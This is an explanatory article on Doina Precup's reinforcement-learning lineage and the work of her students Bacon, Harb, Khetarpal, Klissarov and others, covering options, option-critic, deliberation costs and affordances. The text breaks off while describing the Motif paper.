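# Doina Precup's students and research lineage at McGill and Mila

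## Who trained with Precup, and how does she connect them to Sutton and Barto?

Doina Precup is a Romanian computer scientist who has taught at McGill University in Montreal since 2000. She works on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Her doctoral adviser was Richard Sutton, and Sutton's was Andrew Barto. Barto and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for laying the foundations of RL.

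Dozens of students and postdoctoral fellows have trained with Precup. Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb, Khimya Khetarpal and Martin Klissarov took up the subject of her thesis, how a machine can learn and plan with courses of action that last many time steps. Her doctoral student Emmanuel Bengio and her co-author Zafarali Ahmed are better known for work on other parts of reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

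A learning program, called the agent, acts in an environment one time step at a time. At each step it observes a state, its description of the current situation, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The new state may be partly random, but its probability depends only on the current state and action. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. The agent is not given the probabilities or rewards in advance and has to learn about them by acting. Bengio (2022), in *Generalization, optimization, diverse generation*, gives the example of a game, where winning brings a positive reward and losing a negative one. Regulating a diabetic patient's glucose over time can be described in the same way.

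A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A good policy has to look past the next reward, because a move that pays now can spoil what comes later. The agent therefore tries to maximise a discounted sum of everything to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. Bacon (2018), in *Temporal Representation Learning*, likens γ to an inflation rate that reduces the value of rewards with every step. With γ at 0.9, ten extra steps of delay reduce the value of a reward of 10 to about 3.5. The value function is the expected value of this sum from a given state, or from a state and a choice made in it, if the agent follows a particular policy from then on.

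An agent could estimate a state's value by playing on to the end many times and averaging the results. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton introduced in the 1980s, does not wait that long. Suppose the agent values a state at 5. It acts, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state that it values at 6. With γ at 0.9, the new evidence puts the first state's value at 1 + 0.9 × 6, or 6.4. The gap of 1.4 is the TD error. The agent closes a small part of the gap, say a tenth, and now values the first state at 5.14. In symbols:

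V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s is the old state, s′ the new one and α the fraction of the gap to close. Researchers call this bootstrapping, since the agent corrects one guess with another. It can work because the later guess comes with a real reward attached, and so contains slightly more fact than the earlier one. Once learning is complete, each state's value equals, on average, the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the next state.

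The agent can also use the same error to improve its policy, by taking an action more often when it turns out better than expected. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins published in 1989, applies TD learning to choosing actions in this way. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro combined RL with a small neural network in TD-Gammon, which Bacon says reached a new level of play against the human backgammon champion.

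### From Amherst to Montreal

Sutton came to the University of Massachusetts Amherst with a psychology degree from Stanford. He and Barto were interested in the scientist Harry Klopf's idea that learning from labelled examples could not explain intelligence, and that trial and error, driven by something like pleasure and pain, was necessary. Sutton's 1984 thesis, "Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning", dealt with how any such learner can work out which of its many earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. The thesis also introduced the actor-critic architecture, in which an actor holds the policy and a critic estimates values. The actor adjusts according to whether things went better or worse than the critic predicted. Bacon and Harb later built on that design to have agents learn their own long-lasting actions.

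After about a decade at GTE Laboratories, Sutton returned to Amherst as a senior research scientist. Precup arrived there in 1995 on a Fulbright scholarship, after studying computer science at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca. She earned a master's degree in 1997 and a doctorate in 2000 with the thesis "Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning". The academic line from Barto to Sutton to Precup therefore runs through one university. However, the Turing Award recognises research that Barto and Sutton began in the late 1970s, long before Precup joined them, and is not a measure of the quality of their academic descendants' work.

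McGill hired Precup as an assistant professor in 2000. Sutton, who had moved to AT&T Labs in 1998, took a chair at the University of Alberta in 2003, so both were then training students in Canada. In 2017 both also took on roles at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Sutton helped open its Edmonton office, and Precup has led the one in Montreal while keeping her professorship. Gairdner's *Doina Precup* profile describes her as dividing her time between DeepMind and McGill. She is also a core academic member of Mila, the Montreal AI institute to which many of her students belong. Her students could therefore move between the university and an industrial laboratory without leaving the city. Harb, for example, interned at DeepMind's Montreal office in the summer of 2018 and throughout 2020.

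### The idea she brought with her

In the workshop talk *From temporal abstraction to programs*, Precup (2016) explained temporal abstraction using the example of cooking dinner. At the top level, the cook chooses a recipe and gets the groceries. Below that are steps such as fetching a pot and stirring the ingredients until smooth, and at the bottom are movements of the wrist and arm. A person switches between these levels without noticing.

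A basic RL agent has only the bottom level, because each of its actions lasts one time step. This makes long tasks hard. With ten actions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of a hundred steps. If the agent could instead choose among ten routines of ten steps each, it would face only 10¹⁰ sequences of that length. Learning can also be slow. The simplest form of TD learning passes information about a reward back by one state per update, so the first decision in a long task may go uncorrected for a long time.

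Several groups proposed remedies in the late 1990s. The one that matters most here is the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Satinder Singh published in 1999 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- an internal policy π, which chooses actions while the option runs;
- a termination function β, which gives the probability, in each state, that the option stops there.

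Stirring until smooth is an example of an option. Its initiation set is every situation with ingredients in the pot and a spoon to hand. Its internal policy is the movement of the arm. Its termination function, β, is 0 while there are lumps and 1 when there are none. β can also take values in between. An option with β equal to 0.1 everywhere would last ten steps on average.

To use options, the agent needs a policy over them. It picks an option that it may start in the current state, follows the option's internal policy, and after each step draws at random, with the probability that β sets, whether to stop. When the option stops, the agent picks again. The value of choosing option o in state s then looks much like an ordinary TD target:

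Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

where E means the expected value, k is the number of steps that the option happened to run and s′ is the state where it stopped. One update can now carry information back across k steps. An ordinary action also counts as an option, one that always stops after a single step, so an agent can mix short and long choices in the same calculation.

"Between MDPs and semi-MDPs" (1999) relates options to semi-Markov decision processes, models in which actions take varying amounts of time. The basic semi-Markov model treats each action as a black box. An option instead consists of ordinary actions in an ordinary Markov decision process, so the agent can learn from every step inside it and can abandon it partway if something better turns up. Bacon compares options to subroutines in a programming language.

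Sutton, Precup and Singh showed what an agent could do with options, or subroutines, once it had them, but how to find good ones without a designer's help, a problem known as option discovery, remained open. Nearly two decades later, in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) still described planning with extended actions as well understood and creating them from data as a challenge. Bacon suspects that researchers had put too much effort into letting programmers specify which parts of a problem were interesting. Programs built that way did well on the tasks their designers had in mind but were often too brittle for anything else.

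A deeper difficulty is that the reward for a task does not single out a good set of options. If the agent still has all its one-step actions, the best policy over those actions already earns as much as any policy can, and adding options cannot increase that maximum. For Bacon, the benefit of options is that they help the agent learn and reason quickly when experience is new and uncertain. That answer is reasonable but not settled. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 survey of the field that Precup co-authored, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues concede that it is still unclear what counts as good structure.

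In *Options of Interest*, Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020) point out that much of the later work on option discovery had ignored the initiation set, part of the original definition of an option, because it is hard to learn from data.

### Six trainees and collaborators

| Name | Position at McGill or Mila | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Pierre-Luc Bacon | PhD, 2018 | Precup |
| Jean Harb | Master's, 2016; doctoral study from 2016, completion unconfirmed | Precup |
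| Khimya Khetarpal | PhD, 2022 | Precup |
| Martin Klissarov | Doctoral study, completion unconfirmed | Precup |
| Emmanuel Bengio | PhD, 2022 | Joelle Pineau and Precup |
| Zafarali Ahmed | Mila alumnus, co-author with Precup | Not established |

A thesis is the best evidence of who supervised whom, since the student names the supervisor at the time of the degree. Bacon thanks Precup as adviser. Harb's master's thesis, *Learning Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Merheb-Harb, 2016), also names Precup as supervisor and thanks Bacon for putting up with a "constant bombardment of questions". Bengio names both Precup and Joelle Pineau, the McGill professor with whom Precup ran the Reasoning and Learning Lab. For Khetarpal, Mila's *Khimya Khetarpal* page lists Precup as doctoral adviser, and McGill University's *Team* page dates the degree to 2022.

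Harb went straight from the master's into a doctorate with Precup, with an expected completion date of September 2021 listed on Harb's CV. McGill University's *Doina Precup* page, which includes a 2023 graduate, still lists Harb as a current doctoral student. Harb may have finished late or not at all, or the university may not have updated the entry.

Klissarov is listed as a doctoral student on the same page and still listed McGill and Mila as an affiliation in June 2025, when Klissarov and colleagues released their survey. Its last two authors are Precup and Marlos Machado of the University of Alberta. The joint work makes Machado a close collaborator but does not establish that Machado formally supervised Klissarov.

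Ahmed is an alumnus of Mila, according to Mila's *Zafarali Ahmed* page. He and Precup co-wrote *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020), a paper about which actions are feasible in which states.

### Why the rosters mislead

No single list identifies this group correctly. Precup's own student page, McGill University's *Current Students*, lists none of the six as students. The page is undated and only partly updated. It includes Joshua Holla, who took a master's in 2022, among the graduates, but still lists Neda Etebari Alamdari, who finished a doctorate in 2019, as a current student.

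The lab's *Team* page, by contrast, covers too many people. It lists former students of several professors without indicating who supervised whom. One of them, Josée Desharnais, finished a doctorate in 1999, the year before Precup came to McGill. The list also omits Harb's 2016 master's degree, although the thesis exists, so the absence of a Harb doctorate doesn't prove that Harb never earned one. Precup's individual page on the lab's site goes back only to 2019, so it omits Bacon.

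The Mathematics Genealogy Project undercounts Precup's students. Its *Richard Stuart Sutton* entry lists three doctoral students for Sutton (Precup, David Silver and Rupam Mahmood) and gives Precup five descendants, which should include her students' students. Her own page and her page on the lab's site together name eleven people who finished doctorates with her as supervisor or co-supervisor, and Bacon is a twelfth. The Project takes submissions from the public through a form, so its total depends on which names people have sent in.

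Co-supervision also complicates the lineage, because an academic family tree usually shows one supervisor per student. Two professors may share a student equally, or one may take the lead. Precup's student page records some of these differences, listing her as the secondary supervisor of Philip Warrick and the main supervisor of Bohdana Ratitch. On Mila's *Doina Precup* page, many of her current students have a co-supervisor and several have someone else as principal supervisor, so calling them all "Precup's students" is accurate only in a loose sense.

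Precup sometimes co-supervises with a former student. Bacon became an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and supervised two doctoral students, Arushi Jain and Manuel Del Verme, jointly with Precup. Jain is therefore both Precup's academic child and, through Bacon, her academic grandchild. The *Students* page of Marc Bellemare, who took a master's at McGill in 2007, lists three doctoral students co-advised with Precup.

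Cosmin Paduraru studied under Sutton before working with Precup, although a tree of doctorates would place Paduraru two generations below Sutton. Paduraru took a master's at the University of Alberta under Sutton and Vadim Bulitko, then moved to McGill in 2007 for a doctorate under Precup. Pineau joined as co-supervisor a few years later, and Precup describes the two professors' contributions as equal. Paduraru finished in 2013 and later became a research scientist at DeepMind.

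## How did Bacon and Harb get agents to learn their own options?

Most earlier attempts at option discovery first looked for subgoals, states that seemed worth reaching, and then trained an option to reach each one. A doorway is the usual example, because an agent must pass through it to get from one room to a goal in another. Bacon's 2013 master's thesis was about such bottlenecks. Finding subgoals takes a lot of data, and learning to reach just one can, in the worst case, take as long as learning the whole task. Even if each option reaches its subgoal well, the options together may do the task poorly.

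In *Constructing Temporal Abstractions Autonomously in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Bacon and Precup describe dropping the word "discovery" for a while and asking instead how an agent could learn its options continually, along with everything else. Their answer was option-critic, which they and Harb presented at the AAAI conference in 2017. The designer chooses only the number of options, and the agent learns the internal policies, the termination functions and the policy over options together from the task's reward. It does not learn initiation sets; every option may start in any state.

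### What the critic estimates

Option-critic extends the actor-critic design from Sutton's thesis. Its actor holds the options and the policy over them, written μ, and its critic estimates four connected values. The value of a state is

V(s) = Σₒ μ(o | s) Q(s, o)

or the average value of the options there, weighted by how likely the agent is to pick each one. The value of an option is in turn an average over the actions that its internal policy might take:

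Q(s, o) = Σₐ π(a | s, o) Q(s, o, a)

Taking action a while option o is running brings a reward and leads to a new state s′, with o still running:

Q(s, o, a) = E[r + γU(s′, o)]

U is the value of arriving in s′ with that option. Either the option continues, or it stops and the agent chooses again:

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′, o)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′, o) V(s′)

Suppose the running option is worth 4.8 in the new state, where the average over options is 5.0. If the option stops there half the time, the expected value on arrival is 4.9, which rises to 4.92 if it stops 60% of the time. The option's advantage, A = Q − V, is −0.2, so the agent would do better to stop it more often.

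### The two gradients

The agent stores its policies and termination functions as adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. A gradient gives the direction in which to change those numbers so that the expected discounted return, J, rises fastest. Bacon and colleagues derived one gradient for the internal policies and another for the terminations. The first is

∇J = E[Σₐ ∇π(a | s, o) Q(s, o, a)]

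In words, the agent should shift each option's internal policy towards actions with higher values. Those values include what happens after the option ends, because V appears in the formula for U. Each option therefore changes to help with the whole task, whereas an option with its own subgoal only gets better at reaching that subgoal.

The termination gradient is

∇J = −E[∇β(s′, o) A(s′, o)]

An option should stop more often where its advantage is negative and less often where it is positive. With an advantage of −0.2, the two minus signs cancel and learning makes stopping more likely. If the option were worth 5.3 instead, its advantage would be +0.3 and learning would make stopping less likely. The advantage appears because the formula for U rearranges to Q − βA.

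After each time step, the agent makes a TD update to Q(s, o, a), using r + γU(s′, o) as the target. It then adjusts the internal policy and the termination function of the running option. The critic learns at a faster rate than the actor, so the actor has reasonably current estimates.

### Four rooms and Atari

The first test used a small grid of four rooms that Sutton, Precup and Singh had introduced in 1999. The agent could move up, down, left or right, but a third of its moves failed and took it to a random neighbouring cell. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved to a random place in the lower right room, and the agent continued with what it had learned.

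Bacon and colleagues compared option-critic with two agents that had only one-step actions: an actor-critic and SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. On average over 350 runs, option-critic learned the first task at a similar rate and recovered faster when the goal moved. Its options were also more likely to stop near doorways, a stopping place that Sutton, Precup and Singh had specified by hand in their version. In the thesis, Bacon ran the experiment 5,000 times with two, four, six and eight options. Agents with more options learned more slowly over the first 100 episodes, since they had more to learn, but faster after the goal moved.

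The second test used Atari video games, which the agent had to learn from the images on the screen. A neural network took in the last four frames and produced the option values, termination probabilities and internal policies. Harb wrote the code and ran the experiments. The comparison was with DQN, a DeepMind program that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and was a standard baseline at the time.

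Bacon and colleagues reported that option-critic, using eight options, outscored DQN in Asterix, Seaquest and Zaxxon, three of the four games they tried. Bacon and Precup instead name Asterix, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. In the five-run averages in Bacon's thesis, option-critic beat DQN only in Asterix, by 7,064 to 6,012. It scored lower than DQN in Seaquest (4,644 to 5,286), Ms. Pac-Man (2,226 to 2,311) and Zaxxon (4,082 to 4,977). The evidence that options improved play is therefore weak, but the experiments do show that an agent could learn eight options from scratch, within a single task, and stay fairly close to DQN.

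Some of the options were also easy to interpret. In Seaquest the player steers a submarine that must surface for oxygen. When Harb's agent had only two options, it used one to go up and the other to go down. Bacon and Precup suggested that the option in use served as a simple memory that kept the agent heading for the surface, but they could not explain how these particular options had arisen.

### Why the options shrink

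The main objection to option-critic is that an agent's options tend to get shorter as it gets better at a task. In the extreme, each option lasts one step, so the agent is back to choosing single actions.

The termination gradient explains why. If an agent always picks the option with the highest value, V equals that option's value, so no option can have a positive advantage. For example, if three options are worth 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6 in some state, their advantages are 0, −0.2 and −0.4. Learning makes the second and third more likely to stop there, but doesn't make the first more likely to continue. Because different options are best in different states and the estimates fluctuate during training, every option becomes more likely to stop at some point, and almost nothing reverses the change.

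A little randomness hardly changes this. If the agent picks an option at random 1% of the time, V drops to 4.998 and the best option gains an advantage of 0.002.

The reward does not discourage short options either. Bacon shows this by constructing one option per action, each of which always stops after one step. These options also maximise the return, which is option-critic's only objective.

The problem appears even in the four rooms. The options did not collapse in Bacon's main experiment, apparently because of how he set up the termination functions. But when he added a bias term to those functions, the options ended up stopping almost as soon as they started.

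*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) reports a new four-rooms comparison in which plain option-critic's options lasted 1.46 steps on average after 5,000 episodes. If the options in the original experiment were nearly as short, the agent's fast recovery there may have come more from having several internal policies to choose from than from actions that lasted a long time.

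### Putting a price on stopping

Bacon and colleagues already knew about the shrinking in their first paper, and dealt with it by adding 0.01 to the advantage. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, gave a justification for this addition and turned it into a general method. They drew on bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that a sensible decision-maker allows for its own limited time and computing power. Choosing an option takes thought, they argue, while following one is cheap. The agent should therefore pay a deliberation cost, η (eta), whenever an option stops:

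J = E[discounted reward] − η × E[discounted number of stops]

Longer options spread that cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, its average cost per step is η(1 − γκ). This is the full η for an option that always stops after one step, and about a ninth of η when κ is 0.9 and γ is 0.99.

In the termination gradient, the cost simply joins the advantage:

∇J = −E[∇β(s′, o) (A(s′, o) + η)]

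In the earlier example, the option had an advantage of −0.2, so learning made it more likely to stop. Adding a deliberation cost of 0.3 brings the total to +0.1, so learning makes it less likely to stop. The agent now stops an option only when the alternatives are better by more than the deliberation cost.

Harb and colleagues also use a separate discount factor, λ, to set how much weight the agent gives to the cost of later stops. When λ is 0, the agent considers only the immediate cost, as in the example. When λ equals γ, it treats every stop as a loss of reward, so the values used to compute the advantage also include future costs.

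For their experiments, Harb and colleagues built A2OC, a faster version of option-critic. It follows the design of DeepMind's A3C, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel. Without a deliberation cost, the probability of stopping an option rose quickly to 100%, and adding the cost lowered it. In Amidar, a game in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies, the agent trained with the cost kept to an option along the corridors and stopped mainly at intersections, where it had a choice to make.

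The effect on scores was less consistent. The table compares no cost with a cost of 0.02 at λ = 0. Results for this setting appear in the 2017 paper and, averaged over five runs, in Bacon's thesis.

| Game | DQN | A3C | No cost, 2017 | Cost 0.02, 2017 | No cost, thesis | Cost 0.02, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 740 | 284 | 512 | 880 | 503 | 799 |
| Asterix | 6,012 | 6,723 | 1,950 | 5,400 | 7,543 | 7,799 |
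| Breakout | 401 | 552 | 395 | 430 | 366 | 390 |
| Hero | 19,950 | 28,766 | 2,625 | 20,100 | 12,254 | 22,692 |

Harb and colleagues warn that DeepMind started A3C's test games differently, so its scores may not be directly comparable.

The large gain reported for Asterix in 2017 almost disappears in the thesis, where only one of nine cost settings beat having no cost. The benefit looks more solid in Amidar and Breakout, where all nine settings helped, though only slightly in Breakout, and in Hero, where eight helped. In Zaxxon, agents that counted only the immediate cost never averaged more than 33 points, while those that counted future costs averaged between 399 and 4,460. In Seaquest, A2OC scored about a third as much as DQN at every cost setting.

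### What the deliberation cost leaves unsolved

Somebody still has to choose η. Its effect depends on its size relative to the values in the game, so a cost that works in one game may do almost nothing in another with bigger rewards.

Too high a cost causes the opposite failure, in which the agent uses only one option. With a cost of 0.5, the sums in the termination gradient for the earlier options worth 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so learning makes all three less likely to stop. If the same is true in every state, whichever option the agent picks first will eventually run to the end of the episode. That option's internal policy then has to learn the entire task, which leaves the agent with one ordinary policy. Bacon saw a milder form of this in the four rooms, where agents with a high cost tended to use fewer of their options.

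Researchers are still working on both failures. Ammoura and colleagues replace the fixed cost with one that the agent learns for each state and option. The agent learns to match the cost to the gap between the running option and its best alternative, or to zero if the alternative is at least as good. In the three-option example, the best option would carry a cost of 0.2 and the others none. This gives the agent a reason to stay with the best option without adding a reason to stay with a worse one. Learning the cost requires a separate objective, because an agent that chose the cost to maximise its return would set it to zero.

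Ammoura and colleagues' four-rooms results also show that longer options are not always better. A 2025 method that bases the cost on how long an option has lasted produced options of 27 steps, but the agent took 69 steps to reach the goal, compared with 27 for plain option-critic. A fixed cost of 0.01 lengthened the options from 1.46 to 2.33 steps without shortening the route. With the learned cost, options lasted only three steps on average, and the agent reached the goal in 19.

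In Pinball, where the agent guides a ball around obstacles, the learned cost also helped after the goal moved. The agent succeeded in 52% of its first ten attempts with the learned cost, compared with 18% with a fixed cost. The size of that gain is uncertain because each method had only ten runs and results varied widely between them. Ammoura and colleagues also leave open whether the learned costs and values always converge together.

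The tuning problem reflects a more basic uncertainty about what options are for. Bacon concedes in his thesis that option-critic offers no "full answer as to what good options ought to be". It learns options for a given objective, but somebody still has to supply the right objective. The deliberation cost is one proposal, but it assumes a penalty for deliberation instead of measuring the computation the agent uses.

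Bacon suggests judging options across many tasks, by how much faster they let an agent learn a new one, but says the central difficulty is defining "faster". Another suggestion is to test agents in environments that keep changing while the agents decide what to do. Bacon and Precup give the example of a charging rhinoceros, which leaves no time to work out the perfect move. The missing initiation sets were an easier gap to address, and Khetarpal and Klissarov later worked on them.

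### Where Bacon and Harb went next

Bacon joined the University of Montreal in December 2019, according to IVADO's *Pierre-Luc Bacon* page, and is now an associate professor there. Mila's *Pierre-Luc Bacon* page describes his research group's subject as the "curse of the horizon", the difficulties that arise when an agent's decisions have consequences far in the future.

One recent paper listed there, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, concerns agents trained only on a fixed set of past experience. Such an agent can easily overestimate actions that the data barely cover. Popular methods take a pessimistic approach, penalising unfamiliar actions or limiting how far ahead the agent simulates. Bacon and the other researchers instead train the agent to do well on average across many models of the world that fit the data, while adapting to what it sees.

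They found that, without the pessimism, long simulations were essential for keeping value estimates under control, probably because the agent's guess about what follows a simulation counts for less the longer the simulation runs. With γ at 0.99, a guess 300 steps away has about 5% of its original weight. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, simulated several hundred steps ahead and set new records on seven datasets.

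A second paper, *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks*, applies optimal control to training neural networks. It treats the layers as successive time steps and uses a classic control problem to work out how their weights should change together. The method learns a preconditioner, a transformation that makes a mathematical problem easier to solve. Bacon had used preconditioning in his thesis to explain options, arguing that both require initial effort that should be outweighed by the time saved in reaching solutions. Both recent papers deal with choices whose effects pass through many later steps, though neither is about options.

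Harb came to computer science from a business degree in finance and economics at HEC Montréal. In 2017, between the two option papers, Harb interned at OpenAI for several months, working on how multiple agents can learn to communicate. Harb's personal page at McGill, *Jean Harb*, also lists *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020), written with Tom Schaul, Precup and Bacon.

Harb's network takes a compact "fingerprint" of a policy and estimates how well that policy will do from one set of states. It can evaluate many policies this way, whereas an ordinary value function estimates how well one policy will do from many states. The agent can look for a better policy by adjusting its current one to raise the predicted value, without collecting new data. In the experiments, this produced policies that did better than any of those used to train the network.

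OpenAI later named Jean Harb as a contributor to the reasoning research behind o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The credits do not list what each contributor did, so they do not show whether Harb's work on options played a part.

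## What did Khetarpal and Klissarov add?

In *Options of Interest* (2020), Khetarpal and Klissarov, with Bacon, Precup and Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert, added a version of initiation sets to option-critic, which had lacked them. Khetarpal then worked on how an agent can rule out pointless choices, and Klissarov on how it can learn useful skills without a hand-written reward for each one.

### Learning where an option is useful

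A state is either in an initiation set or outside it. Gradient methods need something that changes smoothly, so Khetarpal and colleagues replaced the set with an interest function, I. Its value is never negative, and is higher in states where the option is more worth starting. The agent multiplies its policy over options, μ, by the interest and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

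μ_I(o | s) = I(s, o) μ(o | s) / Σₒ′ I(s, o′) μ(o′ | s)

If μ gives two options equal chances and their interests are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent picks the first 90% of the time. If interest can only be 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the original initiation set. The agent learns interest along with the rest of the option. In states where one option stops, learning raises the interest of the options that have high values there.

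In the four rooms, an agent with interest functions reached the goal in about 100 fewer steps than one with plain option-critic, averaged over 70 runs. However, the test favored the agent with interest functions, because the researchers fixed μ to choose options evenly, which left plain option-critic no way to learn which option to pick.

The better evidence comes from experiments where both agents learned μ and the task then changed. In a T-shaped maze with two goals, the researchers removed the goal that the agent visited more. The agent with interest functions recovered its earlier performance, but PPO, a popular algorithm without options, did not recover in the time allowed. PPO was best at making a simulated cheetah run forward. When the reward switched to running backward, the agent with interest functions adapted fastest and finished with the highest score, and one of its two options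 still ran forward.

A smooth interest function makes a poor option rare but seldom excludes it completely. Khetarpal's next project was about leaving choices out altogether.

### Modelling only what an action can achieve

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment allows a particular creature to do. Water affords swimming to a fish, for example. *What can I do here?*, which Khetarpal worked on with colleagues during a DeepMind internship, expresses this idea mathematically.

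They start with an intent, the distribution over next states that an action is supposed to produce. An action satisfies its intent to degree ε (epsilon) if the intended and actual distributions differ by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. The affordance is the set of state-action pairs that meet this standard. This definition doesn't depend on reward, so a coffee machine affords making coffee whether or not making coffee is rewarded.

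In a three-by-three grid, for example, an agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays put if it hits the outer wall. This gives 9 × 4 = 36 state-action pairs. If each action is meant to move the agent one cell, 12 pairs fail because the agent hits the wall, and the affordance contains the other 24. If the floor is slippery and one move in five leaves the agent where it was, the intended and actual distributions differ by 0.2. The same 24 pairs then qualify if ε is at least 0.2, and none qualify if it is smaller.

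To plan, the agent needs a model, which predicts where each action leads. It can then use value iteration, which repeatedly compares the actions in each state until the value estimates stop changing. With the affordance, it has 24 outcomes to learn and compare instead of 36. The reduction is larger in environments where most actions are pointless most of the time.

Khetarpal and colleagues proved a limit on how much value the agent can lose by planning with such a partial model:

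loss ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × [2γε + √(ln(2|AF||Π|/δ) / 2n)]

R is the largest reward for one step, |AF| is the number of pairs in the affordance, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best using only those pairs. The amount of data is n, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The term with ε accounts for the difference between what actions are meant to do and what they actually do. The square root term accounts for errors from limited data, and it is smaller when the affordance is smaller.

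The guarantee is loose. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, no policy can lose more than 10, yet an ε of 0.03 brings the first term to 10.8. The experiments are more informative. Planning was clearly faster with affordances on grids larger than about 15 by 15. On a 19-by-19 grid, when the agent had little data, it planned best with a medium-sized affordance, because smaller ones excluded useful actions and larger ones gave it too much to learn. With more data, larger affordances worked better.

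An agent can also learn an affordance. In a box divided by a wall, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which pushes would move the agent in an intended direction, and used it to choose the training data for a partial model. They then tested a push longer than any in training. All five partial models made reasonable predictions, compared with one of five ordinary models. When the long push was towards the wall, an ordinary model predicted that the agent would pass through it. Because the classifier screened out collisions, the partial model only had to learn that a push moves the agent by the push's length. The researchers still had to specify the intents.

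### From taxis to language models

In *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021), Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues extended affordances to options. An option's intent describes the whole course of events the option should produce, such as driving to a passenger and picking them up. The affordance can then serve as an initiation set.

They tested this on a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid, with 500 states and 75 ready-made options, or 37,500 state-option pairs. When they cut the pairs by hand to 4,000, keeping only pickups and drop-offs at the four places that mattered, the agent learned a useful model from much less data. A milder cut to 25,000 pairs made no significant difference. A learned classifier reduced the number to 2,000, and learning became faster as the set shrank.

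Restricting the options only during planning, with a model trained on all 37,500 pairs, did not raise the taxi's success rate, so the improvement came from having less to model. The experiment does not account for the training needed to learn the 75 options.

Khetarpal is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Mila. There, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to large language models (LLMs) in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. An LLM encodes a lot about how the world works, but it is expensive to query and sometimes wrong. The researchers therefore first ask it which actions are possible, and give it hints, such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. They then ask it to predict the results of only those actions.

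The paper proves two theorems. One shows that if an agent reliably completes long sequences of steps that its situation allows, its policy must contain a partial model of the world. The typical error in that model shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. For an agent that always performs as well as possible, the error is about 0.1 at 25 steps and 0.05 at 100. The theorem applies only to agents that already plan well, so it does not establish that any given LLM contains an accurate model.

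The other theorem is about search. If a task needs one particular sequence of four actions and there are 20 to choose from at each step, random search takes 20⁴ = 160,000 attempts on average. If an affordance narrows the choice to five actions, it takes 5⁴ = 625. However, if the affordance leaves out a necessary action, the search never succeeds. Trying the excluded actions occasionally, and adapting how often, solves this problem. For four-step sequences, this takes at most about 30 times as many attempts as trying them at the best fixed rate. In the example, that is at most roughly 19,000 attempts, still far fewer than 160,000.

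In the experiments, a simulated robot arm had to move blocks close together. The table gives the results for three blocks, averaged over four runs. The last row gives the results with a program that lists the possible actions without error.

| Model | Search score | Simulations | LLM calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | More than 4 | 40 | More than 10 |
| Partial | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
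| Partial, perfect affordances | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The partial model found a solution within the budget of four simulations, but the full model did not. Using the partial model did not reduce the number of LLM calls, because asking about affordances also requires calls. With five blocks, the agent earned an average reward of 1.56 using the partial model and 0.79 using the full one. With seven, the averages were 0.21 and −0.84. Four runs of one kind of task are weak evidence, and people wrote the hints. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest having programs identify affordances instead, an approach Khetarpal and Precup helped develop in *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025).

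### Learning about several options at once

Klissarov, who had co-authored the deliberation-cost paper, next looked for a way to learn more from each step. Suppose an agent turns left while following one option. If a second option would also have turned left there, the result is evidence about both, but option-critic updates only the one the agent is following.

In *Flexible Option Learning* (2021), Klissarov and Precup update every option consistent with the agent's action, not only the one it is running. The 1999 options paper had proposed this kind of learning, and Klissarov and Precup made it work with deep neural networks. A setting controls how far the updates spread to the other options. The abstract on Mila's page reports significant gains in performance and data efficiency from adding the method to option-critic.

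### A reward from a language model

Klissarov's work with LLMs began with NetHack, a difficult computer game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. Rewards for particular achievements can be so rare that an agent never finds one. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used an LLM to supply an intrinsic reward, an extra signal that guides learning.

The game often displays short messages, such as "The door opens." The researchers collected messages from earlier agents' games and had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compare 500,000 pairs. For each pair it chose the more promising message or neither. They then trained a small network to give each message a reward r that fits those choices:

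P(message 1 preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

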